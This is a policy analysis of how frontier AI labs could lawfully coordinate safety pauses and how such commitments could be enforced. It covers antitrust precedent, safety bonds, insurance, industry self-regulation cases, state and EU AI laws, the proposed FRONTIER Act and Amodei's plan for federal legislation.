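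*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Hanley and Rao want safety talks to follow a proper structure until Washington offers real leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption is worth money to companies that would otherwise compete. But the Banks–Schiff bill wouldn't give the companies general permission to cooperate, and a lab that used it as cover for fixing prices would still break the law.

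Aidan Gomez goes further and accuses the leading American labs of forming a cartel. His company, Cohere, might benefit if the leaders only slowed down, because it would have more time to catch up. It has more to fear from common standards, such as those the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might write. His charge therefore deserves most attention when the large labs design tests together, which is also the kind of cooperation that courts are more likely to accept.

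The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts whether labs needed an exemption. Most of those it quotes in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, partly because of the engineers' case and partly because other social goals might then be used to justify other cartels.

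Guidance would be quicker to change than a law if AI developed unexpectedly. But it can't bind a court or stop a private lawsuit, so it would help most with incident reports and common tests, which are probably legal anyway. The labs would need a law for a joint slowdown. Google has backed the Banks–Schiff bill, saying it would give the industry "clear rules of the road", according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026).

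### Why a slump makes an agreement look worse

A lab that delays a new model usually gives up sales when demand is strong, but delay can help it when demand is weak. Suppose two labs each sell 100 million units of AI service a month at $10, and the next round of models would force both to cut that price to $8. If they agree to wait six months, each keeps $1.2 billion in revenue it would otherwise have lost. Safety may still be their reason for waiting, but a court would see an obvious commercial motive. Google would have a further motive to agree to a delay with Anthropic because it owns a stake in the company.

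In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that trying to end ruinous competition was no defence to price-fixing. During the Depression, large oil companies had bought surplus petrol from small refiners to stop it from lowering prices. The Court had been more lenient in 1933, when it let 137 struggling coal producers sell their coal through a single agency. Labs that agreed to slow down in a slump couldn't rely on that older decision.

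Falling demand would also make damages easier to prove. Subscribers in *Buist* have to put a value on improvements that never came, but customers who kept paying $10 for something that would have cost $8 could show a loss of $2.

The Banks–Schiff exemption would be least reliable in the same conditions. Latta's version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, protects coordinated delay only if reducing security risks is its "exclusive purpose". One email from a finance director welcoming the effect on prices could cast doubt on that purpose, and the labs would have the burden of proof. They would have a better case if they had chosen the trigger for a pause while business was good and based it on a model's capabilities rather than sales. They would also have to leave each lab free to cut the price of its existing models during the pause.

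### How European law compares

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or effect. Restrictions by object resemble per se violations in America, because regulators don't have to prove that they caused harm. But companies can defend even these by showing that the agreement brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Labs could try to justify a joint pause under this test, although they might struggle to show that consumers gain from waiting.

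The EU also has a safe harbour for joint research, Regulation 2023/1066. For competitors, it applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, so the largest labs might not qualify. Felstead quotes the regulation's account of how research cooperation helps consumers, which includes "a quicker launch" of new products, whereas labs that wanted to pace development would be proposing slower launches.

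In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The case suggests that labs could agree on a minimum level of safety but could not agree to do no more than that.

In the other case, Irish beef processors in a slump had too much capacity and planned to cut it by a quarter, with those who stayed in business paying those who left. In 2008 the EU's highest court held that the plan restricted competition by its object, despite the industry's crisis. The processors could cite the crisis only to argue for an exemption, and the same would probably be true of labs that tried to slow down together while demand was falling.

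## What could bind firms to a shared safety decision?

Several labs might lawfully agree not to use or sell any model above a certain capability level until it passes a set of tests. Retaliation may be too weak to keep a lab from skipping those tests, especially in a slump. A binding mechanism would add another penalty. The labs could put up money that they forfeit if they skip the tests, accept an arbitrator's rulings, buy insurance that depends on passing the tests, or join a body that can expel them. A government could also license frontier development and stop a lab that breaks the rules.

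### How large would a bond have to be?

In the two-lab example, a lab with a discount factor of 0.75 only just keeps the agreement without a bond in a steady market. It treats losing $1 billion in every later year as equivalent to losing $3 billion today. The bond has to cover the gain from defecting minus those later losses. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, and the last column assumes the labs have also swapped 25% of their profits.

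| Situation | Gain from defecting | Later losses, valued today | Bond needed | Bond needed with a profit swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady market | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent slump | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Last good year before a permanent slump | 12 | 3 | 9 | 2.5 |

Without a swap, the bond in either bad situation equals half of what a careful lab earns that year. The lab needs the larger bond while business is still good, when it can most easily raise the money. A year later $4 billion would be enough, but lenders would charge more for it, and a lab considering defecting could refuse to post it. So each lab would have to post $9 billion in ordinary times, when the agreement would hold without any bond.

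Locking up cash would be an expensive way to do this. A discount factor of 0.75 means the lab wants a return of about 33% a year, so a $4 billion deposit that earns 4% costs it about $1.2 billion a year in forgone returns. In the permanent slump, the whole agreement is worth only $1 billion a year to the lab. A bank guarantee would be cheaper, because the bank pays only after a breach and then collects from the lab. But banks can refuse to renew a guarantee when a customer's finances get worse, so the guarantee would have to run for many years from the start.

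These figures also assume that the lab loses the money as soon as it defects. If the dispute takes a year to settle, the $9 billion bond has to rise to $12 billion, because the lab discounts the later payment. Quick detection helps much more. If labs discovered a defection within three months instead of a year, this lab would need no bond in any of the three situations.

An independent trustee could hold the bonds, and an auditor with access to each lab's release records could certify a breach. A lab might try to get around the agreement by calling a new model an upgrade, or by leaving the day before a release. Members would therefore have to give months of notice before getting their bonds back.

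A lab could also challenge the bond in court. American courts generally won't enforce a contractual penalty far above a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. The bonds in the example might pass that test, because a rival's defection costs a careful lab $14 billion in the last good year, or $7 billion in the slump. But that defense is strongest if the forfeited money goes to the other lab, which would give each lab a reason to accuse the other falsely.

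### Can insurers enforce safety?

American nuclear operators have combined peer inspection with pressure from an insurer and a regulator. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of engineers, some from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants from 1 (best) to 5 and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not the public.

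An insurer that the operators own together requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how much INPO needed the commission's support at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that their managers had failed, and the top executives soon left.

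American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. The regulator was also tightening its rules, so not all of the improvement was due to INPO.

Commercial pressure didn't clearly undo this progress. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the market. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had already shown that such reactors ran more, and Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that their safety improved too. A reactor earns nothing while shut for repairs, so its owner had a commercial reason to avoid faults.

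In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to close the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of December, but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost. A regulator may likewise hesitate to stop a lab that is losing money.

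An insurer could cover labs only if they pass the agreed tests, and send its own inspectors to check. But the effect on premiums might be too small to deter careless testing. Suppose careless testing raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 3%. The fair premium on a $10 billion policy would then rise by $200 million, a tenth of what a lab in the two-lab example saves by skipping its safety work. The policy would have to cover $100 billion before the higher premium cancelled out the saving.

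Nuclear operators have to help pay for each other's accidents. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator can owe up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. A similar rule for labs would give each one a financial reason to report a careless rival. But unless the law or customers required insurance, a lab could avoid the rule by going without it, and a lab short of cash might be tempted to. Nuclear operators also served different regions when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so they had fewer commercial secrets to protect from each other than AI labs do.

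### What happened when nobody could punish a breach?

The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow codes on pollution and accidents. At first they didn't have to let outsiders check their compliance, and the programme had no explicit penalties.

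Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Companies with worse emissions for their size and line of business were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the program's reputation than for its rules.

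In two 2013 studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants did, but that the programme cut their accidents by about two-thirds. One explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant, while the neighbours suffer most of the pollution. By the same logic, labs in a voluntary scheme might be better at stopping models from damaging the labs' own systems than at protecting people outside the lab.

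The chemical industry's association later required outside certification under Responsible Care, its safety program. The White House Accord already requires outside auditors, which the original Responsible Care did not, but neither included penalties. The studies of the chemical industry don't isolate how members' safety changed when the industry was short of money.

### Arbitration between companies and workers

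Clothing brands accepted much stronger obligations in Bangladesh. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a five-year contract that eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair.

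Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and had to help the other factories afford them. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year towards the scheme, depending on how much it bought.

The unions could take a brand that broke its promises to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. The unions brought two cases in 2016 and settled both. In January 2018, one of the brands agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair more than 150 factories. By 2021, the factories had finished over 90% of the repairs required by the first inspections.

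During the pandemic, in spring 2020, Bangladeshi manufacturers reported that buyers had cancelled or suspended more than $3 billion of orders. The contract's safety rules remained in force, but they didn't require brands to keep buying, so factories had less income to pay for the remaining repairs. An AI agreement could have the same gap if it required tests but nobody had set aside money for them.

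Labs could sign a similar contract with their employees, or with deployers that depend on their models. Evaluators inside each lab would take the engineers' role, and any party could bring a case if a lab released a model without running the agreed tests. The Bangladesh cases took more than a year, which is far too long for a model release, so the contract would need an emergency arbitrator who could order a temporary halt within days.

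A lab could avoid being bound by refusing to sign and joining a weaker agreement instead. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies did this in 2013, when they created an alliance that did not give unions an equal share of control. A lab that had signed might also ask a court to throw out an arbitration award by arguing that the joint pause broke competition law.

### Expulsion under a public regulator

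Expulsion from a standards body hurts a company only if the company needs to be a member. Almost every American brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, the model for Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, so expulsion closes the business. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms and examines their records. In 2018 it expelled 16 firms and barred 386 people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

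FINRA's inspectors repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering the huge fraud that collapsed in December 2008. He ran it through an investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's authority. FINRA also lost several hundred million dollars on its own investments that year. It survived because firms still had to pay its fees, but a voluntary body for AI labs couldn't count on that income.

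If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI had the same power, its assessors could report a lab that skipped a test, and a panel could expel the lab after a hearing. Unless the law required membership, the lab could keep selling. Cloud companies could refuse to host models from non-members, but agreeing to do so might be an illegal boycott. A lab could also copy Madoff and move the dangerous work to a part of the business that the rules didn't cover, such as internal research.

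A private body might not be able to act quickly even if a law gives it authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. An AI standards body that could shut a lab out of the market would probably need similar government review, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

### Which safety laws bind labs now?

Frontier labs already have some legal duties, mostly to write safety rules, publish them and follow them.

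| Law | When it applies | Main duties for the largest labs |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
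| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents |

California and New York impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that could pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. Most leading Western labs have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

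The fines are small compared with what a lab might gain. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, while a lab in the two-lab example gains $12 billion by defecting. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's sales rate for the third quarter of 2026. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost much more than the fine.

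California's SB 53 could help enforce a joint decision by labs, though none of these laws mentions one. If several labs wrote the same release test into the frameworks they publish under SB 53, any of them that skipped it would break state law. The Attorney General could then act without any rival having to sue.

A commitment written into a lab's SB 53 framework would be fairly weak, because the lab can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can also leave its stricter promises out of the framework. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, as thezvi noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He expects labs to submit one document for the law and another "for real" when it suits them.

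### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would place the heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

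*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require each of those companies to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, and would report at least every six months. Its work would cover models that a company uses only internally. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

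The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the Secretary found that the danger remained. A lab that ignored an order could face a fine of $10 million per violation per day and, if it acted wilfully, criminal charges. For one violation, a year of fines would total $3.65 billion, which is close to the bond that the impatient lab needs in a permanent slump but less than half of what it needs in the last good year.

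Under the bill, labs could proceed without permission until the government found an imminent danger. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. The standard that verifiers would apply is also loose. A lab's precautions would be acceptable if they made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could approve a very dangerous model with enormous expected benefits.

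A lab might also look for a lenient verifier, since it would choose and pay its own. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government report on whether verifiers are independent. Fathom says verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. But the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main worry would be losing their licence.

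If the bill became law in March 2027, the largest labs might not need a verifier until late 2028. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and labs would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first suitable one.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is revising the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The original would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision she outlined on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. Otherwise, a weak federal law could block stronger state measures such as SB 53 and SB 315.

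WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a way to shut their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that goes further and would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. President Trump could then veto the bill, as he has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

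The government can already stop a model in some circumstances. In June 2026 it shut down Fable 5 using export controls, which Congress designed for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. A lab can't plan around a power used this way, and the public can't tell what the lab promised to get the restriction lifted. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency that enforced safety testing and protected competition.

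### Who would report a breach?

Auditors see what a lab shows them, so they may depend on employees to learn about the rest. SB 53 forbids frontier labs to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The largest labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

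The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to private evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers in October over what they told METR, the section probably wouldn't help them. It also doesn't cover most engineers who build models rather than assess their risks, although general employment law may protect them.

Federal protection for whistleblowers is uncertain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, included a section against retaliation. The summary of the FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft's safety provisions, lists no such section. Employees who risk losing their jobs in a slump would need this protection most, and an agreement between labs could provide it by contract. Each lab could promise to let its staff report breaches to the shared auditor,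 and forfeit part of its bond if it punished them for doing so.

### Amodei's plan for a federal law

Dario Amodei wants Congress to go further than the FRONTIER Act. On 30 November, Amodei in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law:

1. Labs would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test and audit frontier models.
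3. Every frontier lab would have to admit the outside evaluators he proposed in September.
4. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government could block models that reached new levels of capability without matching progress on safety.

The power to block models, which Amodei had called for in June, would now cover training as well as deployment. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had also proposed fines that rise with a company's revenue and with repeated violations. Amodei argues that only a law can make every lab comply, which is the strongest reason to prefer one to a bond or a contract. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed the safety law.

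The waiting period, the newest idea, aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. A lab could still sell the new model while it waited, so the rule would cost it less revenue than a ban on releases and might therefore be easier to keep in a slump.

But the wait might not delay AI progress by much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a similar delay for superintelligence. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The two estimates aren't independent, since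 both use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic could reverse them.

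Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when it planned to start training or whether it follows its own 14-day rule. The rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts. A legal waiting period would have the same weakness unless evaluators could inspect records of which model each research team used. thezvi makes a similar complaint about the whole plan, writing that the major labs already test their models, so the law has to specify what happens when a test or an audit goes badly.

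### Would the plan protect the biggest labs?

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated his charge of "regulatory capture" against the November plan. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs but companies that make many small custom models can't.

The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Under the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, if a verifier cost $50 million a year, a company that had just reached $5 billion in revenue would pay 1% of that revenue, and most start-ups would pay nothing. The waiting period might hurt the leading lab most, since it would delay the use of the strongest model while weaker rivals caught up.

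Sacks has a better point about custom models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the operations counted toward the frontier model threshold include those used in the original training as well as in later changes. A small company that substantially modified a large open model might therefore have to publish a transparency report, even though it paid for only a tiny part of the training. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing the company itself used.

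In September, Sacks had made a different argument. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, because they lead the industry and don't need anyone's permission. He added that lawsuits over dangerous products and customers' demand for reliable ones already push labs to be cautious.

This is true for faults that customers notice, and both companies have each paused some work on their own. But a careful lab can still lose customers to a careless rival. Lawsuits also deter the largest disasters least, because a lab, like a deployer, can't pay more than it owns.

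Sacks also doubts that METR is independent, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Whether or not he is right about METR, a law requiring labs to accept evaluators would turn a few organisations into gatekeepers for the whole industry. The government could reduce the danger by assigning evaluators to labs and paying them from a common fee, so that no lab could choose a lenient evaluator or threaten to stop paying a strict one.
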